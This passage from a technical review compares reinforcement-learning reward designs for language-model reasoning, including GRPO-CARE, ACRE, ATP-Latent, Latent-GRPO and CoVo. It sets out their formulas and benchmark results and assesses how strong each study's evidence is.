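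*GRPO-CARE* gives a more informative comparison because it tests several rewards on the same task. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model receives a video filmed from someone's point of view and chooses what that person should do next. The model was trained on 6,000 questions about kitchen videos. The test questions have three levels: familiar kitchens, unfamiliar kitchens, and new settings that include hobbies and work.

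Outcome-only training improved accuracy, but the reasoning matched the answer only 57.9% of the time, according to GPT-4.1. In one example, the model's reasoning favored moving a golf ball to the tee, but its answer was "hit ball with club". GRPO-CARE adds a bonus for coherence between the reasoning and the answer.

1. The model produces a group of responses, each with reasoning and an answer.
2. The algorithm selects the responses with at least average accuracy. When answers are simply right or wrong, these are the correct ones.
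3. A reference model reads the question and the reasoning, and computes the probability of each token of the answer. The average of these probabilities is the likelihood score. Any score above 0.95 counts as 0.95.
4. A selected response earns a bonus of 0.5 if its score is no more than 0.01 below the average for the selected responses.
5. GRPO normalises the total rewards as usual, but without the KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from a reference model.

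The reference model starts as a copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, its parameters are updated to a blend of 99.5% of their previous values and 0.5% of the current model's. After 1,000 steps, the starting parameters would still account for about 61% of the blend. The reference model therefore stays fairly stable but still picks up lasting improvements.

The cap and the margin also limit how much normalisation amplifies tiny differences. If four correct responses score 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, they all count as 0.95 and receive the bonus, so their advantages are zero. With a graded reward, normalisation would turn these small gaps into advantages between about −1.3 and +1.3. But a response that misses the bonus still gets the full penalty, whatever the size of the bonus. If the scores are 0.96, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.80, the last response gets an advantage of −1.73.

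The paper compares this with several alternatives. The last column gives the share of responses whose reasoning supports the answer:

| Training method | Familiar kitchens | New kitchens | New settings and tasks | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 52.3 | 53.2 | 46.7 | 57.9 |
| KL penalty with slowly updated reference | 54.7 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| Same, only on accurate responses | 55.1 | 53.8 | 49.2 | 61.7 |
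| Same, with separate penalties for reasoning and answer | 54.8 | 54.9 | 47.5 | 76.8 |
| No KL penalty | 55.4 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 70.0 |
| Graded likelihood reward | 56.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 80.3 |
| Reference model answers again | 55.2 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 86.4 |
| GRPO-CARE | 57.0 | 57.0 | 53.4 | 82.4 |

On the hardest level, GRPO-CARE gained 6.7 points in accuracy over standard GRPO. Removing the KL penalty alone gained 4.6, so the consistency bonus accounts for only the remaining 2.1, or about 28 of the 1,321 questions. The split is similar in familiar kitchens, but in new kitchens the bonus contributed 2.6 of the 3.8 points. Removing the penalty and adding the bonus raised consistency about equally, by 12.1 and 12.4 points. The table has a single figure per method, so the smaller differences could be partly chance.

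More consistency didn't always mean more accuracy. Having the reference model answer again gave the highest consistency, 86.4%, but accuracy on the hardest level was 49.4%, lower than with neither a KL penalty nor a consistency reward. The graded reward also fell short of that baseline on the hardest level. *GRPO-CARE* attributes these results to noise from sampling new answers and to overfitting to imperfect likelihoods. The normalisation may have made both problems worse by enlarging small differences among correct responses.

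Dropping the KL penalty may not help with every coherence reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps a model close to the data on which a learned reward is accurate, which is unnecessary with a rule-based answer checker. ATP-Latent's coherence reward depends on a learned decoder, but Zheng and Lee set the penalty to zero to let the model find new ways of reasoning. They don't test whether a small penalty would keep the decoder more reliable.

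### ACRE's option shuffling

ACRE, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, turns their shuffling test into a reward. The extra reward compares the model's answers before and after shuffling:

$$r_c = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the two answers agree and are correct,} \\ 0.9 & \text{if they differ and exactly one is correct,} \\ 0.3 & \text{if they agree and are wrong,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

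ACRE adds this to the ordinary reward for the first answer. Leaving out format and length, the totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 2.0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 |

For a response whose first answer is correct, consistency adds only 0.1, half as much as ACRE's bonus of 0.2 for a correct response of suitable length. The reward does more for responses that choose the wrong option first and the right one after shuffling, which get 0.9. This partly protects sound reasoning from a mistake at the last step. In effect, ACRE checks each chain of reasoning against the answer key twice. It also gives a small reward when both answers agree on a wrong option, which a gated reward never does.

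Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 9,200 questions about videos and images:

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, three video test sets | 61.1% | 61.5% | 63.7% |
| Average accuracy, two maths test sets | 56.8% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling, MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling, VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
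| Reasoning matches answer, MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |

Ordinary GRPO made answers more stable under shuffling but lowered the judge model's rating of consistency, so the two metrics measure different things. ACRE improved both. The larger gain was in stability under shuffling on MMVU, which is close to what the reward trains directly.

Most of the gain in video accuracy came from MMVU, where ACRE scored 65.6% and GRPO 60.8%. Huang and colleagues also used MMVU to compare six settings of the reward's coefficients, and 65.6% was the best result. The other five settings scored between 62.9% and 64.5%. All six beat GRPO, but reporting the best of them on the same benchmark probably overstates the gain somewhat. Raising the reward for disagreement from 0.9 to 1 gave 64.5%, so most of the improvement remained even when a correct first answer earned nothing extra for consistency.

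This problem is less likely to affect the results on other tasks. After training only on videos, ACRE scored 68.8% on MathVista and 45.7% on MathVerse, compared with 67.3% and 44.5% for GRPO. Generating the second answer increased training time by only 24%, from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours, because the model didn't have to produce its reasoning again.

### Adding consistency when the answer key is unreliable

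A gate makes sense only if the correctness reward is trustworthy. In Jing and colleagues' system, ConVLM, GPT-4.1 writes pairs of questions about an image together with the answers, and the answers are often wrong. One pair asks whether a batter has hit the ball, and whether the ball is flying towards the batter or away. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{con}},$$

where $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 if the response matches GPT-4.1's answer and $r_{\text{con}}$ is 1 if the model's answers to the two questions are compatible. This measures consistency between answers to different questions, not between the steps of one solution, but the problem of weighting it is the same.

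A model earns 1.5 for being both correct and consistent, 1 for being only correct, 0.5 for being only consistent, and 0 for being neither. Correctness is judged against GPT-4.1's answer, so when that answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong but still earns 0.5 if its answers are consistent. A gate that rewarded consistency only when the answer was marked correct would withhold that credit. However, without a gate, two compatible wrong answers also earn 0.5.

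A 3-billion-parameter version of ConVLM answered both questions in a pair correctly 64.4% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the original model. Lowering the consistency weight from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced this to 60.3%, while replacing the paired questions with examples from another dataset reduced it to 41.7%, so the training data seems to matter more than the exact weight. Jing and colleagues' ablation doesn't include training on the paired questions with the accuracy reward alone, which would have shown how much the consistency term adds.

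## Results from reinforcement learning on latent reasoning

Reinforcement learning raised ATP-Latent's average accuracy on four arithmetic test sets from 45.8% to 47.7%. The coherence reward probably contributed, but the direct evidence is a single training curve. Other methods have gained as much or more without decoding any steps, mostly by changing how the noise works or how the latents receive credit for a right answer.

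### Why vectors are hard to train this way

GRPO needs samples that differ from one another and a probability for each step, which the update can raise or lower. The model assigns probabilities to words but not to Coconut's fixed vectors.

The usual remedy is to add random noise to each vector and work out how likely that noise was. If the model computes $l_t$ and the noise has standard deviation σ, the noisy vector $\hat{l}_t$ has a probability density proportional to

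$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \hat{l}_t - l_t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The density is highest when the noisy vector is close to the one the model computed. ATP-Latent calculates the density the same way, using the spread it predicts. It also multiplies the density by the stop head's probability of continuing or stopping at that point, so training adjusts the length of the reasoning too.

These densities are much more sensitive to model updates than word probabilities are. GRPO divides the density of each step under the current model by its density at the time of sampling. With ATP-Latent's settings, clipping can apply when this ratio is outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. The vectors in Llama-3.2-1B have 2,048 dimensions, so if an update moves the mean by only one hundredth of the noise's standard deviation in every dimension, the ratio falls outside that range for about two samples in three.

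Özeren and Assenmacher (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, tried GRPO without giving the latents a probability. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason with six Coconut latents, then applied GRPO on 10,000 maths questions, adjusting only the probabilities of the words after the latents. Accuracy did not measurably improve, while the same algorithm improved a version of the model that reasons in words. Without noise, all the samples in a group shared the same latent reasoning, so GRPO could not compare better and worse chains.

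They also tried to train the latents directly. They trained a small extra layer to predict from each latent whether the answer would be right, then trained the model to produce latents for which the predicted chance of a right answer was high. Training was unstable and accuracy didn't improve. One likely reason is that the predictions were reliable only for latents similar to those the layer was trained on, and the objective didn't keep the model's latents close to those. These results are evidence against two particular designs more than against reinforcement learning on latents in general.

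### ATP-Latent's scores

Zheng and Lee tested their models on GSM8K and three sets that differ from the training data. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in GSM8K with larger ones, MultiArith contains arithmetic problems with several steps, and SVAMP varies the wording and structure of simple problems. All the models below start from Llama-3.2-1B, and "RL" stands for reinforcement learning:

| Training | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | Average | Tokens |
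|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, supervised | 52.3 | 12.3 | 94.4 | 58.0 | 54.3 | 25.4 |
| Coconut | 35.6 | 8.2 | 86.1 | 37.0 | 41.7 | 9.3 |
| Coconut, then RL | 40.0 | 9.3 | 90.0 | 42.7 | 45.5 | 9.3 |
| Coconut, then SIM-CoT | 40.0 | 9.7 | 88.9 | 45.3 | 46.0 | 9.3 |
| Coconut, SIM-CoT, then RL | 42.1 | 10.2 | 90.6 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 9.3 |
| ATP-Latent, supervised | 40.0 | 9.3 | 90.0 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 8.2 |
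| ATP-Latent, RL with coherence only | 40.9 | 9.5 | 90.6 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 8.2 |
| ATP-Latent, RL with full reward | 42.3 | 9.8 | 94.4 | 44.2 | 47.7 | 8.4 |

Zheng and Lee's headline result is that ATP-Latent scores 4.1 points higher than a SIM-CoT model that had no reinforcement learning and scores 43.6%. A fairer comparison is with the model trained with Coconut, SIM-CoT and then GRPO, which reaches 47.1% without a coherence reward, VAE or stop head.

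ATP-Latent scores lower than that model on GSM-Hard and SVAMP, and 0.2 points higher on GSM8K. Its average lead of 0.6 points therefore comes almost entirely from MultiArith. Every MultiArith score in the table corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 180. If the test set has 180 questions, ATP-Latent got seven more right.

Plain Coconut gained 3.8 points from an outcome reward alone, twice as much as ATP-Latent gained from its full reward. Coconut had more room to improve because it started lower, and it finished about where ATP-Latent started. Reinforcement learning didn't help CoLaR, which compresses several words of reasoning into each latent and went from 42.0% to 41.8%.

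Written reasoning still scores much higher, at 54.3%, although it uses three times as many tokens. The written-reasoning model had only supervised training, so the gap would probably be wider if it had also been trained with GRPO. In *Latent-GRPO*, reinforcement learning added 5.3 points to written reasoning with the same base model.

An outcome reward led the image model Monet to stop using its latents, but ATP-Latent's reasoning and answer together grew slightly, from an average of 8.2 tokens to 8.4.

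### The run without coherence

The models in the table differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the coherence reward, so Zheng and Lee retrained ATP-Latent without the coherence term in the reward. Its accuracy on GSM8K was clearly lower than with the full reward. They show this result as a curve and give no scores for this model on the four test sets.

The curve is reasonable evidence that the coherence bonus helped on questions like those in the training data. It doesn't show whether the difference would appear in a second pair of runs or on the other three test sets. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain from 45.8% to 47.7% came from the outcome reward and how much came from the coherence bonus.

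It is also unclear why the coherence bonus helped. Zheng and Lee believe that it favours better reasoning among the correct samples. Another possibility is that it keeps the latents readable, because latents that drift away from those the decoder was trained on are more likely to lose the bonus. In that case, the bonus could be holding the model near its starting point, like the KL penalty that Zheng and Lee switched off. Adding a small KL penalty to the run without the bonus would test this.

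The benefit could also come simply from ranking the correct samples. Another score, such as the probability the model gives its own answer, might work just as well. A comparison would show whether agreement between the steps matters.

### Coherence as the only reward

When Zheng and Lee dropped correctness from the reward, the average still rose by 0.9 points. The GSM8K score also rose by 0.9 points, or about 12 of the 1,319 questions. More than half of the improvement in the average came from SVAMP, where the model trained without the correctness reward scored 46.0%, higher than the model trained with the full reward.

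The paper reports that the GSM8K improvement took place in the first 800 training steps. The data set aside for reinforcement learning contains about 77,000 questions, and the batch size is 16. If that means 16 questions per batch, one pass through the data would take about 4,800 steps, and the improvement would cover only the first sixth of that pass. The paper doesn't specify which point in training produced the 46.7% average, so it could be a favourable one.

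The coherence-only version also kept the format reward. If the supervised model sometimes left out the marker that introduces its answer, learning to include it could raise measured accuracy without changing its reasoning. A run with the format reward alone would test for this.

### Discrete Latent Reasoning

*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* gives a more complete ablation of a reward based on decoded steps. Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, turns written solutions into images, compresses the images, and replaces each resulting vector with one of 10,000 codes. The model learns to produce these codes as if they were words. This solves the problem of noise and probabilities, because the model assigns each code a probability and can sample from them.

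The reward combines the model's own answer with the one that a frozen model gives after reading the decoded steps:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{again}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}},$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the model's own answer is correct and $r_{\text{again}}$ is 1 if the frozen model's answer is correct. Unlike ATP-Latent's bonus, the second term has no gate. A wrong answer still earns 0.25 if its decoded steps lead the frozen model to the right one.

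With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

| Training | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MultiArith | SVAMP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 48.0 | 14.7 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 57.3 |
| RL without the second answer | 59.6 | 16.2 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 61.6 |
| RL with the second answer | 63.3 | 18.3 | 98.3 | 72.7 | 63.2 |

The reward for the second answer added about 1.6 points to the average, roughly a quarter of the total gain from reinforcement learning. It helped most on GSM8K and made no difference on MultiArith, where the model was already close to 100%. This comparison is better evidence than ATP-Latent's curve because it covers four test sets and changes only the reward.

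The coherence reward may not measure reasoning, because the frozen model may solve the problem from the question alone. If it gets the right answer for every sample in a group, all the samples receive the same coherence reward, which cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The reward therefore has an effect only in groups where some of the decoded texts help or mislead the frozen model.

Decoding errors can also distort the coherence reward. One GSM-Hard question asks how long a lemon tree takes to pay for itself if it grows 2,256,855 lemons a year. The model correctly answered one year, but the decoded text multiplied the $90 planting cost by the $1.50 price of a lemon. A model that followed this text could easily reach a wrong answer, and the correct sample would then lose the bonus.

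Reinforcement learning couldn't replace the supervised stage. Without that stage, accuracy on GSM8K was only 21.4%. *Latent-GRPO* also starts from a supervised latent model, because reinforcement learning alone did not reliably teach a model to reason in latents.

### Changing the noise

In *Latent-GRPO*, each latent token is a weighted average of the vectors for the ten most likely words, and random noise changes the weights. The method makes three changes to GRPO and uses neither a decoder nor a coherence score.

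It leaves out any chain that reaches the length limit without finishing, as mentioned earlier. The second change concerns the direction of the update. In Soft-GRPO, an earlier method from Zheng and Lee, the first update to a word's log-probability is proportional to

$$A\,(1 - e^{-\xi}),$$

where *A* is the advantage and ξ is the noise added to that word's score. Suppose the chain was successful, so that *A* is positive. If ξ is 1, the factor in brackets is 0.63 and the word becomes more likely. If ξ is −0.5, the factor is −0.65 and the word becomes less likely, although it was part of a successful chain. The noise in question, called Gumbel noise, is negative 37% of the time.

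*Latent-GRPO* treats this as a mistake and shifts the noise so that it is always positive. Adding the same amount to every word's score doesn't change the weights, so the model explores much as before and the shift mainly affects the update. The diagnosis is debatable, because a negative ξ tends to reduce a word's weight in the latent, and if the chain then succeeds, a standard update should favour a lower weight. But the shift helps a lot in practice. Without it, accuracy fell sharply and eventually collapsed on both easy and hard problems.

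The third change prevents the model from averaging different solutions. For the egg problem, one correct chain may begin with "16 − 3 = 13" and another with "3 + 4 = 7". If GRPO rewards both, it pulls the first latent towards a point between them, which may not represent any useful step. When several samples are correct, *Latent-GRPO* therefore lets only the one with the highest average log-probability update the first latent. This matters less for later latents, because the chains have separated by then.

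The table gives average accuracy on each group of four test sets:

| Problems and model | Latent, supervised | Soft-GRPO | Latent-GRPO | Written reasoning with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.2-1B | 50.5 | 50.7 | 58.3 | 58.0 |
| Harder maths and science, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 41.7 | 37.5 |

*Latent-GRPO* improved on the supervised latent model by 7.9 and 14.8 points. It also matched or beat written reasoning, with chains less than a third as long. It used the same arithmetic sets and base model as Zheng and Lee's experiments, but the supervised training and the type of latent token differed.

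### Using dropout to get a probability

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via a Surrogate Policy* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes SLPO, a method for existing latent models that compute fixed vectors. SLPO adds noise through dropout, which switches off a random 10% of values inside the network. For each step, it runs the model four times with different dropout and calculates the mean and spread of the resulting vectors. It then scores the vector the model used as if it came from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.

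You et al. also add a stop head. They first sample chains of latents, have the model answer after each length from 3 to 12, and train the stop head to favor lengths that give the right answer. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then adjusts both the latents and the stopping point.

They tested Coconut and CODI, each with two base models, on three arithmetic sets. The table shows the averages. The last two columns count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct:

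| Model | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 16 attempts, before | 16 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 40.9 | 42.1 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.8 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | 22.3 | 25.0 | 37.1 | 41.4 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 54.6 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 62.2 |

In most cases, accuracy improved more with several attempts than with one. Accuracy with 8 and with 16 attempts rose for every combination of model and test set, by up to 12.1 points. But CODI's single-attempt accuracy hardly changed. With Llama on GSM8K, it went from 55.22% to 55.27%, a difference of less than one question. SLPO also raised the limit from 6 latents to 12, and CODI with GPT-2 used nearly all 12, so some of the improvement could come from extra computation.

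Scores from different papers aren't comparable here, even for the same method. Coconut with Llama-3.2-1B scores 21.2% on GSM8K in this study and 20.5% in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, but 35.6% in Zheng and Lee's. The gains within each study are more informative than the final scores.

You et al. also compared SLPO with LEPO, a reinforcement learning method for soft tokens. A soft token is a mixture of word vectors weighted by the model's probabilities for those words, so LEPO can use these probabilities instead of estimating a distribution from dropout. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, LEPO solved 27.0% of problems from the AMC 2023 maths competition on the first attempt, compared with 24.1% for ordinary GRPO and 32.5% for SLPO. On AIME 2025, a harder exam, LEPO scored 1.0% and SLPO 3.3%.

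### Averaging over several answers

Another problem is that the final answer is a noisy measure of the latents' quality, since good latents can lead to a wrong answer by chance and poor ones to a right answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise by sampling several answers from the same latents. For each question, the method samples two chains of latents and four answers from each chain. A chain's score is the fraction of its answers that are correct, so a chain with three correct answers scores 0.75. The method compares the two chains' scores to compute a GRPO-style advantage for each chain, and each answer also gets its own advantage. An extra loss trains the model to reproduce the better chain.

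The average over five maths and science test sets was 70.2% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 75.3% with a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO averaged 68.5% with both. Most of the 6.8-point gap with the larger model comes from one science test, ARC-Challenge, where GRPO scored only 61.1% despite reaching 81.8% with the smaller model. Without that test, the gap is 3.2 points. HRPO, another method that uses latents, reached 74.1% with the larger model.

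Zhao and colleagues also measured how well the answers identify the better chain. They compared the ranking from a few answers with one based on 32 further answers. Ties counted as half an error, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Before training, the error rate was 38% with one answer per chain and 26% with eight. After training, the rates were 47% and 44%. By then the chains for a given question were nearly equally good, so the reward was a poor guide to which was better.

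Normalisation still turns small differences between such chains into full-size advantages, so many updates late in training must reflect luck. A coherence score could help choose between these chains if it predicted which latents lead to right answers more often, but Zhao and colleagues don't use one.

### Rewarding every loop

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, study a different kind of latent reasoning. Their model, Ouro, writes its reasoning in words but runs the same layers several times before each word. The words still provide the random variation that GRPO needs, but GRPO uses only the word probabilities from the last loop, so the earlier loops get feedback only indirectly.

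Their method, RLTT, replaces the log-probability in the update with a weighted sum over the loops:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \omega_t \log P^{(t)}(y),$$

where $P^{(t)}(y)$ is the probability of the chosen word *y* after loop *t*, and the weights $\omega_t$ add up to 1. Suppose the probability of writing "13" is 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. GRPO acts directly only on the 0.9. RLTT acts on all three, so after a correct answer it also teaches the first loop to predict "13".

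Williams and Tureci trained both versions for 140 steps on the same problems. Across four difficult maths sets, RLTT scored 5.8 points higher than GRPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 10.9 points higher with a 2.6-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 16.7% (5 of 30 questions) to 33.3% (10 of 30).

Part of this advantage probably comes from shorter answers. RLTT's responses became much shorter during training, and the evaluation capped GRPO's responses at 3,072 tokens. RLTT had the same limit or a lower one, but a limit lowers scores more when responses are long. Williams and Tureci describe token efficiency as RLTT's core advantage.

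The RLTT paper also describes an earlier method, LSRL, which, unlike RLTT, rewards decoded text. LSRL decodes the intermediate states of another looped model and has GPT-4.1 nano score the resulting text. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.1 on MathQA, another set of maths problems. RLTT avoids the extra computation of decoding and calling a judge model.

### What "stable" means in these studies

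"Stable training" could mean that a run doesn't collapse, that repeated runs end up in about the same place, or that validation accuracy rises steadily. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Latent-GRPO* provides the most direct evidence about collapse. On arithmetic, its accuracy held up for the full 10,000 steps, while GRPO on written reasoning collapsed early in the same setting. Standard GRPO on the latent model collapsed every time.

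Collapse can also mean a loss of variety, where the model gives the same solution every time it tries a problem. ATP-Latent doesn't show this. Zheng and Lee sampled 64 attempts per problem, and reinforcement learning increased the share of problems solved at least once at every number of attempts up to 64. The decoded steps also showed a wider range of valid solutions after training. In RLTT, the model's word choices became much less random, but Williams and Tureci report that accuracy still improved well with more attempts, and they interpret the drop in randomness as greater confidence.

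There is much less evidence about repeated runs. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* reports averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations mostly between 0.1 and 0.4 points. Zheng and Lee average five runs for methods that involve randomness but don't report the spread. Neither paper specifies whether training was repeated or only evaluation. You et al. use three seeds, but these change the dropout during testing, so they don't measure how much training varies.

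Validation curves are more common, and they show that the choice of checkpoint matters. In one setting of Zhao and colleagues' method, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 84.6% and ended at 83.4%. This 1.2-point drop is too small to call a collapse, but it is larger than ATP-Latent's gain from coherence alone. Zhao and colleagues' main GSM8K result, 84.5%, also appears in a comparison that uses the best checkpoint of each run.

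Zheng and Lee's comparison of training with and without the coherence bonus is also a validation curve. It supports the claim that the bonus improves accuracy during training, but it doesn't show that the bonus makes training more stable. Testing stability would take several runs with the bonus and several without, to see whether the bonus reduces the spread in final accuracy or the number of runs that collapse.

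## Training on consistency without answer labels

When a model attempts the same problem many times, the right answer is often the most common one. Several training methods therefore reward agreement between samples, or the model's own confidence, instead of using an answer key. With written reasoning, these methods can raise accuracy about as much as training with labels does. But the gains mostly come early, and accuracy often falls if training continues.

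### When agreement points to the right answer

Correct solutions to a problem all reach the same answer, while incorrect ones tend to reach different answers. In the egg problem, forgetting the muffins gives 26, and a subtraction error might give 22. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 18, in 40% of its samples and each of five wrong answers in 12%. Most of its samples are wrong, but in 16 samples it will answer 18 about six times and give each wrong answer about twice, so the most common answer is probably right.

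Majority voting fails when many samples share a mistake. If half the samples leave out the eggs Janet eats for breakfast, the wrong answer of 24 gets 50% of the votes and the correct answer of 18 gets 40%. Drawing more samples then makes 24 more likely to win.

TTRL, short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this vote as a reward. Each sample with the most common answer gets 1 and the others get 0. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a KL penalty that holds the model near its current version. If training on this reward ran to its optimum, the new probability would be

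$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With β = 1, three such rounds would raise an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. A real update makes only part of each round's change, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so if the model already favours 24, the probability of 24 rises.

He and colleagues call this sharpening, and they argue that confidence rewards have the same effect. They trained a small model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them.

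### How CoVo scores the steps

A vote uses only the final answers. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoVo, which also uses the reasoning steps. The idea is that in sound reasoning, the steps start to point to the final answer early and keep pointing to it, while in flawed reasoning they shift between answers.

1. The model produces 16 samples for a question. CoVo splits each sample into *T* steps and lists the different final answers as candidates.
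2. For each sample, the model measures how likely every candidate would be at each point in the reasoning. State $s_0$ is the question alone, $s_1$ adds the first step, and so on up to $s_{T-1}$, which contains every step except the last.
3. The distance from a state to a candidate *y* is the average negative log-probability of the candidate's tokens:

$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j}\log \pi(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j}).$$

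4. Consistency is the share of states that are closer to the sample's own answer than to any other candidate. Volatility is the number *i* of the last state that is not, divided by *T*.

Take the clean egg solution with a closing sentence, "She makes $18", as its fourth step. Suppose the candidates are 18, 24 and 26, each a single token, and the model gives them these probabilities (invented for illustration):

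| Text so far | 18 | 24 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.25 | **0.30** | 0.10 |
| + 16 − 3 = 13 | **0.50** | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| + 13 − 4 = 9 | **0.85** | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| + 9 × 2 = 18 | **0.97** | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Three of the four states favour 18, so consistency is 0.75. The only exception is state 0, so volatility is 0/4 = 0.

Now add two wrong samples. One forgets the muffins: "16 − 3 = 13", "Each egg sells for $2", "13 × 2 = 26", "She makes $26". The other forgets breakfast: "16 − 4 = 12", "Each egg sells for $2", "12 × 2 = 24", "She makes $24". The table shows a plausible favourite at each state:

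| Sample's answer | Question only | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Consistency | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 26 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 26 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 1 | 0 |

CoVo correctly ranks 18 above 26, but it ranks 24 highest because the model leaned towards 24 before it wrote any steps. Confident mistakes are a problem for CoVo as well as for voting. More generally, a model that settles on its answer from the question alone gets perfect scores whatever it writes afterwards, so high consistency doesn't show whether the steps affected the answer.

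### From the scores to a reward

CoVo combines the scores of all samples that give the same answer. The simplest way would be to average consistency minus volatility, but Zhang and colleagues considered this too sensitive to outliers. They instead treat each sample as an arrow whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. With *G* samples for an answer, the reward is the length of the combined arrow divided by *G*:

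$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \text{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \text{Vol}_i,\ \sin \text{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert.$$

Volatility therefore affects the reward less than the name CoVo suggests. If an answer has only one sample, its reward equals its consistency, because volatility changes the arrow's direction but not its length. If all the samples for an answer have the same volatility, the reward is the same whether that volatility is high or low. Volatility lowers the reward only when it differs between samples, and the effect is small. Two samples with a consistency of 0.75 and volatilities of 0 and 0.5 get 0.73, compared with 0.75 if their volatilities were equal. Consistency also captures much of the same information as volatility, because a sample that settles on its answer early has many later states that agree with it.

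All samples with the same answer get the same $r_{\text{int}}$, so the egg sample that computes 24 and then answers 18 gets the same reward as the clean solution. CoVo uses the steps to choose between answers, whereas ATP-Latent's gated bonus uses them to choose between samples that already have the right answer.

CoVo also needs the samples to disagree. If they all give the same answer, there is only one candidate, so every sample has perfect consistency. To keep the samples varied, Zhang and colleagues add a curiosity bonus for unexpected steps:

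$$r_{\text{cur}} = d(s_i, s_{i+1}) - \ln\big(\text{KL}(P_{i+1}, U) + 1\big).$$

The first term measures how unlikely the words of the next step were under the model. It is 0.69 if each word had a probability of 0.5, and 2.30 if each had a probability of 0.1. The second term compares the model's predictions, *P*, with a uniform distribution, *U*, and grows when the predictions concentrate on a few words. It is meant to stop a few extremely unlikely words from dominating the bonus.

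### Does looking at the steps help?

Zhang and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on maths questions without their answers. CoVo uses Reinforce++, a training algorithm similar to GRPO, so they also ran Reinforce++ with labels. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with an average over all seven test sets in the last column:

| Training | Labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC 2023 | Average |
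|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 63.6 | 85.9 | 40.0 | 51.8 |
| GRPO | Yes | 67.4 | 88.7 | 45.0 | 54.4 |
| Reinforce++ | Yes | 67.6 | 88.7 | 45.0 | 54.4 |
| TTRL | No | 67.8 | 88.6 | 45.0 | 54.4 |
| CoVo | No | 68.2 | 88.7 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, CoVo solved two more than TTRL and four more than GRPO. The standard error of a score near 68% on 500 problems is about two points, or ten problems. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the differences between methods, since they all answered the same problems, but a two-problem lead is still very small. More than half of CoVo's lead over TTRL in average score comes from one extra problem on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems.

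With the other two models, CoVo beat TTRL on MATH-500 by one problem each. The results consistently favor CoVo, but they give almost no evidence that using the intermediate steps improves on a vote over final answers. They support the broader claim that training without labels can match training with them, at least over one pass through the data.

The parts of the reward contribute unequally. The same model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 when trained without the curiosity bonus and 61.8% when trained with only the bonus, which was lower than its score before training. Subtracting volatility directly, again without the bonus, gave 66.4%.

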